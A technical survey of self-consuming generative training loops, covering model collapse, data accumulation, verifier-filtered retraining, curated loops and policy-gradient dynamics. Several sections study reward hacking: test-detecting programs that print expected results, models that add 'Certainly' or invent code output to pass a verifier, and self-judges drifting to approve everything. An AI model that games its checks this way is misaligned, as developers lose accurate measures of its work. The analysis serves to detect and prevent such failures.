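With a constant fraction λ, the gap shrinks as λᵗ. At λ = 0.9, about a tenth of the gap is left after 22 rounds. If real data are correct half the time and the model starts at p = 0.2, p reaches 0.47 after those 22 rounds.

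The real share can also fall over time. Hardt proves that the model still converges to P* as long as the real shares add up to infinity. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the gap after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its original size, which goes to zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the gap shrinks only towards half its original size.

These results are for the population limit, where any constant share of real data is enough. With finite samples and fitting errors, that share also determines how accurate the model can be.

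If real data in the two-answer example are correct 20% of the time, and 100 of the 1,000 training examples in each round are fresh real ones, sampling noise no longer accumulates without limit, because each round multiplies earlier errors by 0.9. The standard deviation of p settles at about 0.029, compared with 0.013 if all the data were real. In general, the estimate is about as accurate as one from n(1 − λ²) real examples, where n is the number of training examples per round and λ is the fraction the model generated. Here that is 190 examples.

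A recurring fitting error requires more real data. If each round adds an error e in the same direction, the total settles at e/(1 − λ), where λ is the synthetic share of the training data. At λ = 0.9, the total is ten times e. A developer who measures e = 0.5% and can tolerate a total of 5% therefore needs at least 10% real data. To measure e, the developer can fit a new model to a very large sample from a known model and compare the two.

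The real data must also be fresh. If the loop reuses the same real examples every round, the model stays close to those examples and lacks whatever they leave out. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024) derives error bounds for simple diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. It finds that, with the real data fixed, adding synthetic data first makes the bound worse and then, past a threshold, improves it.

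A limited model family can raise the real share needed for stability. Bertrand and colleagues proved that retraining is stable near the best available model if the initial model is good enough and the real share is large enough. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, give a general version of the condition. For a single model with k synthetic examples per real one, it is

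kM / (α + k(α − Lε)) < 1.

Here α is the curvature of the loss on real data, M measures how strongly the training gradient responds to changes in the model that supplied the data, ε is the distance between the model's outputs and the real data, and L limits how much the curvature changes with the data. If the model has one parameter and can match the data exactly, then ε = 0 and M = α. The left side becomes k/(1 + k), the synthetic share, so any amount of real data is enough, as in Hardt's result. If M = α but Lε is half of α, the condition requires k < 2, which means a real share above one third. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a loop that violates it may still be stable.

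### Keeping all the old data

Many developers add new data to a pool instead of throwing the old data away. In Hardt's analysis, the current model already matches the pool, so adding its own outputs changes nothing except the pool's size. Only the new real data move the pool towards P*, and they make up a smaller and smaller part of it. If every round adds r units of real data and g units of generated data, the gap shrinks roughly as

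t^(−r/(r + g)).

The exponent is the fraction of each round's new data that is real. If each round adds equal parts real and synthetic data, the exponent is 1/2, and a tenth of the gap is left after about 100 rounds, ignoring constants. The constants can matter a lot. Reaching a tenth takes 126 rounds if the initial pool is as large as one round's additions, and about 1,000 if it is ten times as large.

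| Real share of each round's new data | Rounds to a tenth of the gap, training on new data only | Rounds to a tenth of the gap, keeping everything (ignoring constants) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 100 |
| 10% | 22 | 10 billion |

A pool corrects a bad start very slowly, but it also preserves a good one. If the initial data are real, the gap is zero in the population limit and stays zero as generated data are added. Even with finite samples, little diversity is lost, because the samples added in round t make up only 1/t of the pool. Their noise multiplies diversity by 1 − 1/(nt²) instead of 1 − 1/n. For n = 1,000, the total loss over infinitely many rounds is about 0.06%, even if no real data arrive after the start.

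Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, proved a similar result for linear regression, where each model labels the data for the next. Let c be the squared error from training once on real data. If each round's data replace the last, the error after t rounds is ct. If the data accumulate, it is

c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²),

which never exceeds cπ²/6, or about 1.64c. After 100 rounds, replacement gives 100c and accumulation 1.63c. They also looked at replacement with a sample that grows as fast as the pool would have. The error is then about 5.2c after 100 rounds and keeps growing with the logarithm of t, so extra synthetic data help but can't fully substitute for keeping the real data.

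### The founding experiments

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. This reduced its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 115 to 34. They then had the model continue every 64-token block of the training text, fine-tuned the next model on the continuations, and repeated the process, with five runs per setting. With no real data in later rounds, they reported a loss in performance of "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance worsened only slightly.

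Later models produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability, but also some that the original would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced text about jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

Finite samples are probably not the main cause of this damage. Shumailov and colleagues generated text by beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations instead of sampling from the model. This is a strong form of the sampling bias that Alemohammad and colleagues describe. Penalising repeated phrases doubled the perplexity instead of helping.

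Alemohammad and colleagues trained image generators from scratch in each generation, on faces and on handwritten digits. With only synthetic data and unbiased sampling, both quality and diversity fell, and the digits were illegible by the tenth generation. Biased sampling kept the images realistic, but diversity fell even faster. Adding a fixed set of real images slowed the decline. With enough fresh real images in every generation, quality and diversity did not decline and the starting model no longer affected the results, as Hardt's formula would predict.

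Bertrand and colleagues also worked with images, but continued training from the previous model. A diffusion model trained only on faces it had generated produced visibly worse ones. Training on half real and half synthetic data gave similar quality to retraining on real data alone.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues compared replacement with accumulation by training small language models on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories, and generating a new collection of the same size each round. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment tests whether models preserve a distribution, not whether human text is special. The table gives the test loss per token.

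| Model and sampling temperature | Round 1 | Round 4, accumulating | Round 4, replacing | Round 10, replacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, temperature 1 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| The same model, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters, temperature 1 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

Replacement did far more damage at temperature 0.3, which favours likely tokens, than at temperature 1. Over ten rounds, the small model's perplexity rose from 6 to 18 at temperature 1 and to about 19,000 at temperature 0.3.

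The improvement under accumulation is harder to interpret, because the fourth model trained on four times as much data as the first and took more gradient steps. When the researchers gave the replacement loop equally large datasets, its loss still rose, reaching 2.18 for the small model. Dataset size alone therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two loops, but accumulation might work less well on a fixed training budget. Accumulation also didn't completely stop the decline in one type of image generator, whose faces gradually lost details such as glasses.

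### Why researchers disagree about collapse

Alemohammad and colleagues concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the error level off in one of the same experiments. Both descriptions can be right. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) notes that the error in such loops stops growing but stays above that of the first generation. Whether this counts as collapse depends on whether the word means getting worse than the first model or having errors that grow without limit.

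A definition can even reverse the verdict on a single run. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, compare a model's error with that of a model trained on the same number of real examples, and speak of collapse if the ratio grows without limit. In the regression example, accumulation keeps the error below 1.64c. But after t rounds the pool is t times as large, and that many real examples would have reduced the error to about c/t. The ratio therefore grows in proportion to t, although the error itself is bounded. (Wu and colleagues' theorems exclude samples that grow this fast.)

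Under another definition, a model has collapsed when more data no longer improves it. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result called strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The harm can be small, as a simple version shows. Suppose real data are correct half the time, and 0.1% of the training data always come from an old model that is correct 20% of the time. The trained model can then never get closer than 0.0003 to the real rate, but sampling error is larger than this gap until there are almost 3 million examples.

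*Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) counts eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argues that many of the catastrophic predictions depend on unrealistic training setups. For pretraining on web text, this is mostly convincing. Human writing does not disappear when model outputs are added to the web, and people continue to write, so completely replacing real data with synthetic data is a poor model of what happens there. Shumailov and colleagues' concern about rare content is harder to dismiss, because average loss can look fine while a model forgets unusual facts or minority dialects. The language-model experiments above also used models of at most about 126 million parameters.

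Replacement is more realistic inside a single developer's training loop. On-policy training discards old rollouts after each update and may use no real data. A verifier or a penalty usually stops such a loop from drifting, but the calculations here include neither.

### When models train on one another

The web contains the outputs of many models, and developers also deliberately train models on other models' outputs. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studied a case in which every model learns from all the others. According to Wu and colleagues, its results suggest that such training can improve performance while making the models more alike.

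Wu and colleagues let models train on each other's outputs in any pattern. They draw an arrow from each model to every model that trains on its outputs, and treat as stable anything that never updates, such as a source of natural data or a frozen model. Under their assumptions, a model collapses if it belongs to a group that receives no data from a stable source, even indirectly, or if it trains directly or indirectly on the outputs of such a group. All other models avoid collapse, including those that train only on synthetic data.

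A model can collapse even if most of its training data is real. In one example, three models train only on one another's outputs, and a fourth trains on natural data plus the outputs of one of the three. The fourth collapses if its share of natural data is anything below 100%. But this result is for infinitely many rounds. If only 10% of the fourth model's data comes from the closed group, it inherits a tenth of the group's error, or a hundredth of the squared error, so a developer might not notice the problem for a long time.

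Small changes in which models learn from which can have large effects. In another example, a frozen model is at the top of a hierarchy, and none of the models below it collapse. If the frozen model starts learning from one of them, they all collapse, even though one of them also trains on natural data.

Wei and colleagues ask how different two models remain if they have different real data. Suppose each model trains on equal parts of its own real data and the other's outputs, and fits this mixture exactly. Let d₁ and d₂ be the averages of some feature in the real data, and f₁ and f₂ its averages in the models' outputs. Then f₁ = (d₁ + f₂)/2 and f₂ = (d₂ + f₁)/2. Subtracting gives f₁ − f₂ = (d₁ − d₂)/3. The loop is stable, but the models differ only a third as much as their real data do.

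Wei and colleagues ran experiments with four image generators that exchanged images over repeated rounds of fine-tuning. Increasing the share of synthetic data reduced image quality in every arrangement. When the models had different real data, a larger synthetic share and more connections between models generally made their outputs more alike. Models that trained in isolation stayed different from one another, but Wei and colleagues attribute this to instability. Differences between models are therefore good evidence of a healthy system only if quality also holds up.

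### What a chain of learners converges to

Resampling calculations predict that diversity will fall, but they give no reason beyond chance why some outputs survive and others don't. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) addresses this question for languages, which change as each generation learns from the one before. Every learner starts with the same prior, a probability p(h) for each hypothesis h about the language. It sees data d from its predecessor, updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities, and uses it to produce data for the next learner.

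If one learner's hypothesis has the distribution p(h), its data have the matching distribution p(d), and the next learner's hypothesis has the distribution

Σ p(h | d) p(d) = p(h), summing over d.

The prior is therefore a stationary distribution of the chain. As long as the chain can get from any hypothesis to any other, its distribution over hypotheses converges to the prior from every starting point. In the long run, the result depends only on the learners' shared bias and not on the original language.

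In the two-answer example, suppose every learner starts with a uniform prior on p and sees 1,000 answers. The average of p then moves towards 0.5, halving its distance about every 347 rounds. In the end, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A model that counts frequencies ends up at 0 or 1 instead, so the outcome depends on how the learner generalises.

This result carries over to language models only if each round starts from the same prior. That is roughly true if developers retrain from scratch with the same architecture and procedure, or restart fine-tuning from the same pretrained model, but not if they continue from the latest weights. Griffiths and Kalish's chain forgets the original data because each new learner starts over. A Bayesian learner that kept its beliefs from round to round would retain what it had learned from that data, because exact Bayesian updating does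 not forget, as Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*.

Training would also have to sample a model in proportion to its posterior probability. Gradient descent may behave more like a search for the single most probable hypothesis, and a chain of learners that always choose that hypothesis can exaggerate the prior's preferences. The learners must also have a correct model of how their data was generated, which rules out any filtering, beam search or low-temperature sampling that they don't account for. Finally, the chain must receive no outside data, since even a small share of real data keeps pulling it back toward that data.

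A self-training loop also needs a learning step. When a fixed model repeatedly rewrites its own text, its parameters don't change, and *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the variety of sentences can even increase.

A developer can test whether a shared prior is driving a loop by running it from two different initial datasets with everything else the same. If the prior dominates, the two runs should converge toward the same distribution of outputs. With large samples this could take hundreds of rounds, so a difference that remains after ten rounds is weak evidence that the prior doesn't dominate.

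## Predicting what rejection sampling and filtering amplify

A filter gives a self-training loop a direction that plain self-training lacks, because the outputs it keeps differ systematically from the model's outputs as a whole. The next model learns to produce more outputs like the ones that were kept.

### Retraining as reweighting

Suppose a model gives output y the probability pₜ(y), and a filter keeps y with probability a(y). The pass rate A is the average of a(y) over the model's outputs. A model that fits the surviving outputs exactly has

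pₜ₊₁(y) = pₜ(y) × a(y)/A.

The selection factor, a(y)/A, is above 1 for outputs that pass more often than average. A is the same for every output, so each round multiplies the odds of output y against output y′ by a(y)/a(y′). If a(y) stays fixed, then after t rounds pₜ(y) is proportional to p₀(y)a(y)ᵗ.

Picking the best of several outputs also fits this pattern. Suppose the model gives two answers and a perfect verifier picks a correct one if there is one. The new probability of a correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)² = p(2 − p), so the selection factor is 2 − p. Over four rounds, p rises from 0.20 to 0.36, 0.59, 0.83 and 0.97.

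Picking one output from K samples multiplies any output's probability by at most K. A pass-fail filter has no such limit. At a pass rate of 1%, it makes every passing output 100 times as likely. With unlimited samples, a perfect filter would raise the probability of a correct output from 0.2 to 1 in a single round.

An analyst can use the recursion without knowing a(y). If 4% of the raw outputs and 6% of the outputs that survive filtering contain an apology, an exact refit will produce apologies 6% of the time. This prediction requires one batch of samples and no training.

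### Random errors, fixed errors and exploits

Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones, with fresh random errors every time. Each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by nine, so they go from 0.25 to 2.25 to 20.25, and p goes from 0.20 to 0.69 to 0.95. The effect depends only on the ratio of the two acceptance rates, so a verifier that accepted 45% and 5% would have the same effect but need twice as many samples. A ratio of 1 leaves p unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

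Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, found the same boundary for GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that scores each output against others sampled for the same prompt. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python and added artificial errors to the rewards. Accuracy improved when the verifier was more likely to accept a correct program than an incorrect one, and fell when it was less likely to. In their theory, random errors slow training but don't change its end result, as long as the verifier remains more likely to accept correct outputs than incorrect ones.

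If the verifier's errors are fixed, p stops changing after the first round. Suppose the verifier always accepts the same 90% of correct solutions and the same 10% of incorrect ones. The first round still takes p to 0.69, but every output of the new model then passes the filter, so p stays at 0.69 in later rounds. Running the verifier several times on the same outputs shows how much of its error is random, but detecting errors that it repeats every time requires an independent check.

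The worst case is an exploit, a wrong answer that the verifier always accepts, such as a program that detects the tests and prints the expected results. Here the exploit starts as 1 in 1,000 answers, and the verifier makes random errors on all the others, as before.

| Round | Correct answers | Exploit | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 0.1% | 26.1% |
| 4 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 90.0% |
| 20 | 96.0% | 4.0% | 90.4% |
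| 50 | 50.8% | 49.2% | 94.9% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

Accuracy peaks at round 4, but the pass rate keeps rising. A developer who watches only the pass rate would see steady progress.

The exploit overtakes the correct answers after about ln(200)/ln(1/0.9) ≈ 50 rounds, where 200 is the initial ratio of correct answers to exploits. Making the exploit a thousand times rarer only delays this to round 116, if the developer draws enough samples to find it at all. The fraction of correct answers that the verifier accepts matters much more. If it accepted half of them, the exploit would overtake them in 8 rounds. If it accepted 99%, this would take about 527 rounds, and if it accepted all of them, the exploit would never gain on them. False rejections only waste samples when there is no exploit, but when there is one, they determine how fast it gains on the correct answers.

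### What curated loops converge to

Image services such as Midjourney show users four candidates for each prompt, and the ones that users pick can end up in training data. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed this loop. A curator sees K outputs and picks each with a probability proportional to w(y) = e^r(y), where r is a reward that stands for the curator's taste. When K is large, the selection factor is w(y)/E[w], and the average of w in the next round is

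E[w²]/E[w] = E[w] + Var(w)/E[w].

The average therefore rises whenever outputs differ in reward, and it rises faster the more they differ. (The pass rate in the table never falls because the same identity holds with a(y) in place of w.) Ferbach and colleagues proved that, for finite K, the increase is at least (K − 1)/K times the variance of w, divided by the largest possible w.

The process stops only when all remaining outputs have the same reward. If the starting model gives the highest-reward outputs any probability, the limit is the starting distribution restricted to those outputs. Outputs that tie for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to each other, so a coarse reward with many ties preserves more diversity than a fine-grained one.

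After t rounds of curation with large K, the model's distribution is proportional to p₀(y)e^(t·r(y)), which is exactly the policy that maximises expected reward minus 1/t times the KL divergence from the starting model. Ten rounds are therefore equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL coefficient of 0.1, and each further round weakens the penalty.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, their model generated 50,000 images and a simulated curator selected 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model collapsed to aeroplanes. In a more worrying test, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its top prediction, whatever the class. Although this reward didn't target any particular class, the class proportions became more and more unequal, because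 the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) models disagreement among curators by adding random variation to each candidate's reward, r. If this variation has the same distribution for every output, the limit is still the starting distribution restricted to the highest-reward outputs. If some outputs are more divisive than others, the paper finds that curation with very large K selects the outputs with the highest average of e^r, which need not have the highest average reward. Suppose every curator gives one output a reward of 1, while half give another output 2 and the rest give it −1. The averages of e^r are 2.7 and 3.9, so the divisive output is selected even though its average reward is only 0.5.

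The limit can also be fragile. Zhao and colleagues prove that if some outputs are almost as good as the best, an arbitrarily small change in rewards can move the limit to a completely different set of outputs. This matters less to developers who run only a few rounds, because a small reward error can change the limit while hardly affecting the first ten rounds. If the verifier accepts one answer 91% of the time and another 90%, the first eventually dominates, but its odds relative to the second take about 63 rounds to double.

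### Mixing in reference data

Developers can hold a curated loop in place by adding data from a fixed reference distribution in every round. Let c be the curated share of the training data. In the two-answer example with a perfect best-of-two choice, and with the starting model's outputs as the reference data,

pₜ₊₁ = (1 − c) × 0.2 + c × pₜ(2 − pₜ).

At c = 0.5, p settles at 0.45, and at c = 0.9, at 0.91. In the exploit example, an equal mix of surviving outputs and the starting model's outputs keeps the exploit at about 0.6% permanently. But correct answers then settle at 55%, whereas the loop without reference data reached 99% before the exploit took over. Verified correct solutions would make better reference data, though a developer who had plenty of them would have less need for the loop. Stopping early is another option, but detecting that accuracy has peaked requires a check other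 than the verifier.

Zhao and colleagues show that the loop approaches the same limit from any start if the reference share is above 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of outputs curators choose among. This threshold is 50% for two outputs and 75% for four. Under this condition, small errors in the reward have small effects. For example, with four candidates and 80% reference data, changing every reward by up to 0.1 shifts at most 10% of the probability. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, as the two-answer example with only 10% reference data shows. They also prove that with infinitely many candidates, any positive reference share is enough if the reference distribution includes the highest-reward outputs. The strict requirement for large finite K therefore probably comes from the method of proof.

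Users' tastes may also change in response to what the model shows them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) represents taste as a vector that moves a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the model's outputs in each round. Without reference data, every possible output has an equilibrium in which the model produces only that output and users have come to prefer it. An output takes over if it has distinctive features and starts with a large enough advantage in both the model and the users' preferences. With enough reference data, there is a single equilibrium and the starting point no longer matters.

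The theorem requires a very large share of reference data, more than five sixths even when users barely discriminate between outputs. When users discriminate as sharply as in the CIFAR-10 experiments, the proof allows a curated share of only about 1 in 10 billion. Wei and colleagues ran the experiments with a curated share of 10%, and class proportions stayed near uniform whether users initially preferred aeroplanes or cats. This is weak support for the theorem, because 10% of the training data could hardly have made the two runs very different. In the runs without reference data, the initially preferred class took over, with aeroplanes rising from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. But β was 0.01, so users' initial preferences still made up at least 82% of their final ones, and fixed preferences would probably have led to much the same result.

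The composition of the reference data can matter more than the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to stay above 8% of outputs. When reference data made up half of the training data and was drawn evenly from all ten classes, all four fell below that level. When reference data made up only a third, but an algorithm chose it to favour the four classes, all four stayed above 8%.

Reference data offer less protection against deliberate manipulation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) mixed real images with images that malicious curators had selected. The real images pulled the model's outputs towards the real distribution, but a limited number of them did not protect the model adequately.

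### How STaR and ReST fit in

STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) was an early version of this loop for language models. The model writes reasoning for each question, and the developer fine-tunes it on the attempts that reach the known answer, then repeats the process. When the model fails a question, it gets the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it. In ReST (Gulcehre et al., 2023), the developer samples a large set of outputs and fine-tunes the model on those above a reward threshold, raising the threshold over several rounds before sampling again.

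Both can be read as expectation-maximization, a standard method for fitting models with hidden variables, where the hidden variable is the reasoning. The first step finds the distribution of reasoning given that the answer is correct, which is π(y)r(y)/A for a pass-fail reward r. Rejection sampling draws from exactly this distribution. The second step fits the model to those samples. In the population limit, each repetition raises the log of the pass rate or leaves it unchanged.

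They can also be read as policy-gradient methods. In the two-answer example, the push from rejection sampling was the policy gradient divided by the pass rate. The same holds in general at the start of a round, when the gradient for imitating the surviving outputs is

E[r(y) ∇ln π(y)]/A = ∇J/J = ∇ln J,

because the expected reward J is the pass rate A. Later steps in the same round use increasingly old data, and the two methods diverge.

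With many prompts, the result depends on how the developer selects among the surviving samples. If the developer trains on all of them, a prompt with a 90% pass rate supplies nine times as many examples as one with a 10% pass rate, and the first step increases the average pass rate. If every prompt supplies the same number of examples, the first step increases the average log pass rate, which gives harder prompts more weight.

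Filters that check only the final answer cannot separate sound reasoning from a lucky guess. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) reports that often 20–40% of solutions with the correct answer contained an arithmetic error or an inconsistency. The recursion predicts that filtering will not reduce this share, because every solution with the correct answer passes. The share may even grow in a real network, because bad arithmetic that happened to give the right answer on one problem can carry over to others.

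The same experiments measured the overlap between a model's outputs, which rises as diversity falls. The overlap score doubled from 0.32 to 0.64 without a filter, but rose only to about 0.40 with a filter on final answers. The unfiltered loop therefore lost more diversity than the filtered one, although the curated-data theorems might suggest that a filter always reduces diversity.

### How verifiers fail in practice

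Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared different kinds of verifier error on arithmetic problems. They trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters with reinforcement learning instead of filtering, and added errors to an otherwise perfect verifier. Random errors slowed training but hardly affected final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer it classified as English. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

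Accepting wrong answers did lasting damage. When the verifier accepted any answer that contained the word "Certainly", the models learned to start with it, and accuracy stopped improving at a mediocre level. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero. The models had learned to write Python-like code and make up its output instead of doing the step-by-step arithmetic that had worked.

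The reweighting formula explains part of this. If a model answers a prompt correctly 1% of the time, and another 5% of its outputs are wrong but contain the magic word, then 83% of the accepted outputs are wrong. If it answers correctly half the time, the same 5% makes up 9% of the accepted outputs. Exploits therefore become common first on hard prompts. A model that stored separate probabilities for each prompt would confine the exploit to those prompts, but a network can also generalize it to easy ones.

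The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. In one test, the verifier accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, and accuracy levelled off. Egashira and colleagues then had it accept only near misses on one side of the correct answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, yet the results got worse. Accepting near misses on both sides had kept the models roughly on target, whereas the one-sided range seems to have pushed them towards consistent over- or underestimates. Using a perfect verifier in one step out of ten mostly fixed the runs that had levelled off, but the collapsing runs needed it in every other step.

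Acceptance rates can also change as the model improves. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured how often a fixed language-model verifier accepted wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. It accepted 12% of wrong solutions from a half-billion-parameter model, but 55% from a 14-billion-parameter model, whose mistakes were harder to spot. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct solutions in both cases, the odds multiplier falls from 7.5 to 1.6. A calculation based on the verifier's performance at the start of training would then greatly overestimate how much filtering helps in later rounds. Stronger verifiers accepted only 5–9% of a 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers on harder problems, but one of them rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it also rejected some correct ones.

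Rajput and colleagues also studied a loop in which a stronger model rewrites the rejected answers and the weaker model trains on the rewrites. They derive an error floor of about q₀β₀, where q₀ is the initial error rate and β₀ is the share of errors that the verifier accepts. In the two-answer example with fixed errors, the floor is 0.8 × 0.1 = 8%. Plain filtering ends with 31% wrong answers because it discards the rejected prompts instead of supplying correct answers to them. The floor remains theoretical, since training made the weaker model worse in their experiments. The verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate ranged from 14% to 32%. These figures come from a single training run, but the gap is so large that another run would probably show it too.

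A verifier can also stop distinguishing good outputs from bad ones without any visible error. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) tested a language-model judge meant to block training sets with too little diversity. In 9 of 37 configurations, the judge gave the same score at all four levels of imbalance. All nine involved the smallest of three judges, the one in actual use. A judge like this has an odds multiplier of 1, so the loop becomes plain self-training. Developers can catch the problem by regularly testing the judge on examples with known flaws.

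### When the model is its own judge

When a model judges its own outputs, no new information about correctness enters the loop. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang et al., 2024) explains how training can still help, through a process it calls sharpening. A model may give its best answer a higher probability than the alternatives and still rarely produce it, so finding that answer can take many samples. Training the model on the outputs it rates highest does this search in advance. The paper's main analysis uses the model's own log-probability as the rating.

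Sharpening favours whichever answer was already more likely. Suppose the model in the two-answer example samples two answers and keeps the one it assigns the higher probability. It keeps the incorrect answer unless both are correct, so p falls from 0.20 to 0.04 and then to 0.0016. Starting from 0.6, p would rise to 0.84 and then 0.97. If the correct answer is the more probable one on 60 of a test's 100 questions, sharpening moves accuracy towards 60%, whatever it was before. This helps if only 45% of the model's sampled answers were correct, but simply choosing its most probable answer to each question would have done as well.

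A model can do better if it is better at checking answers than at producing them. Song and colleagues, in *Mind the Gap* (2024), measure this as the improvement in accuracy when a model filters its own outputs. For a pass-fail judge, the reweighting formula gives

improvement = p(1 − p)(a₁ − a₀)/A,

where a₁ and a₀ are the acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers. With p = 0.2 and acceptance rates of 90% and 10%, the improvement is 0.49. Song and colleagues found that a relative version of the gap grew with the amount of computation used in pretraining. They found little or no gap on factual questions, where checking an answer requires the same knowledge as giving it. Over repeated rounds, the improvement disappeared after two or three. Fixed errors would produce this pattern, since one exact round removes everything that the judge can recognise as wrong.

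The judge may also change during training. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes how a model that shares its parameters between answering and judging ends up approving almost everything. One cause is that the model tends to be overconfident about the answers it produces easily. The other is the loss part of the two-part gradient, which vanishes for a fixed reward but not for one that depends on θ. The data part improves the answers according to the current judge, while the loss part raises the judge's scores for answers the model already gives. The objective favours neither. Once the judge approves everything, the measured reward is at its maximum and selection stops. A developer can remove the loss part by using a frozen copy of the model as the judge, though the copy may still miss the same errors as the model.

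Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, used GRPO to train a model with 2 billion parameters on scores it gave itself. After each answer, mostly to a question about itself, the model gave itself a score from 0 to 9 with no criteria. The reply containing the score was rewarded only for including a valid number, so training didn't directly encourage high scores. Zhong ran this 60 times, 30 with each of two wordings of the request for a score. All runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but they produced very different models. Some claimed to have feelings, one called itself the Guardian Angel of China, and others produced strings of hyphenated words or announced that their answer deserved full marks.

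The scores provided little training signal. When asked to grade its answers before training, the model named a single number in only 71 of 248 replies, and 42 of those were 9. If nearly all outputs get the same score, chance differences in the early samples can determine what the model learns to prefer, and its later ratings may reinforce that preference. This resembles the lock-in that Wei and colleagues prove for users whose tastes follow the model. Zhong calls the experiment mostly a toy project and did not test most of the design choices separately, so it is unclear how much of the variation comes from self-reward rather than ordinary randomness in training. Many of the trained models also answered "yes" to almost any question, which makes their claims to have feelings hard to interpret. Even so, an analyst should run a self-judging loop several times before predicting where the next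 run will end.

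## Estimating how fast policy-gradient training moves and where it stalls

Policy-gradient training changes a model in small steps, whereas filtering followed by an exact refit can transform it in a single round. An analyst therefore has to estimate how long policy-gradient training will take as well as where it will end. Both depend heavily on how often the model already produces the highest-reward outputs.

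### From the gradient to a replicator equation

Suppose the model chooses from a fixed list of outputs for one prompt, and each output y has its own parameter, the logit θ(y). The softmax function then gives

π(y) = e^θ(y) / Σ e^θ(y′), summing over all outputs y′.

Raising θ(y) increases π(y) at the rate π(y)(1 − π(y)) and lowers every other π(y′) at the rate π(y)π(y′). The expected reward J = Σ π(y)r(y) therefore changes at the rate

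∂J/∂θ(y) = π(y)(r(y) − J).

The difference r(y) − J is the output's advantage, A(y). Gradient ascent moves each logit at the rate π(y)A(y), and the probabilities then follow

dπ(y)/dt = π(y)[π(y)A(y) − Σ π(y′)²A(y′)],

where time t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

This resembles the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, dπ(y)/dt = π(y)A(y), in which each type in a population grows in proportion to its current share and its advantage over the average. But Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, point out that the softmax policy gradient contains an extra factor of π(y), which slows the growth of rare outputs. The exact replicator equation comes from the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the output distribution rather than by how much it changes the parameters.

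Both equations assume that an output's reward doesn't depend on the other outputs in its group, which is false if a judge ranks the outputs against one another. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) derives the same kind of equation for this case, with an effective payoff in place of the reward. If the algorithm subtracts the average reward of the other outputs in the group, the payoffs sum to zero, and training in effect searches for an equilibrium of a contest between copies of the model.

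### How long the two-answer example takes

With exact gradients, the push on θ in the two-answer example and the change in p per unit of θ are both p(1 − p), so

dp/dt = p²(1 − p)².

Integrating this gives the time from a starting value p₀ to p = 0.5:

1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀).

The table compares this with three other updates. The methods use different step sizes, so the numbers are only comparable within a column.

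| Starting p | Policy gradient | Policy gradient divided by the standard deviation of the reward | Natural gradient | Supervised training on the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 0.01 | 108 | 20 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.001 | 1,013 | 63 | 6.9 | 7.9 |

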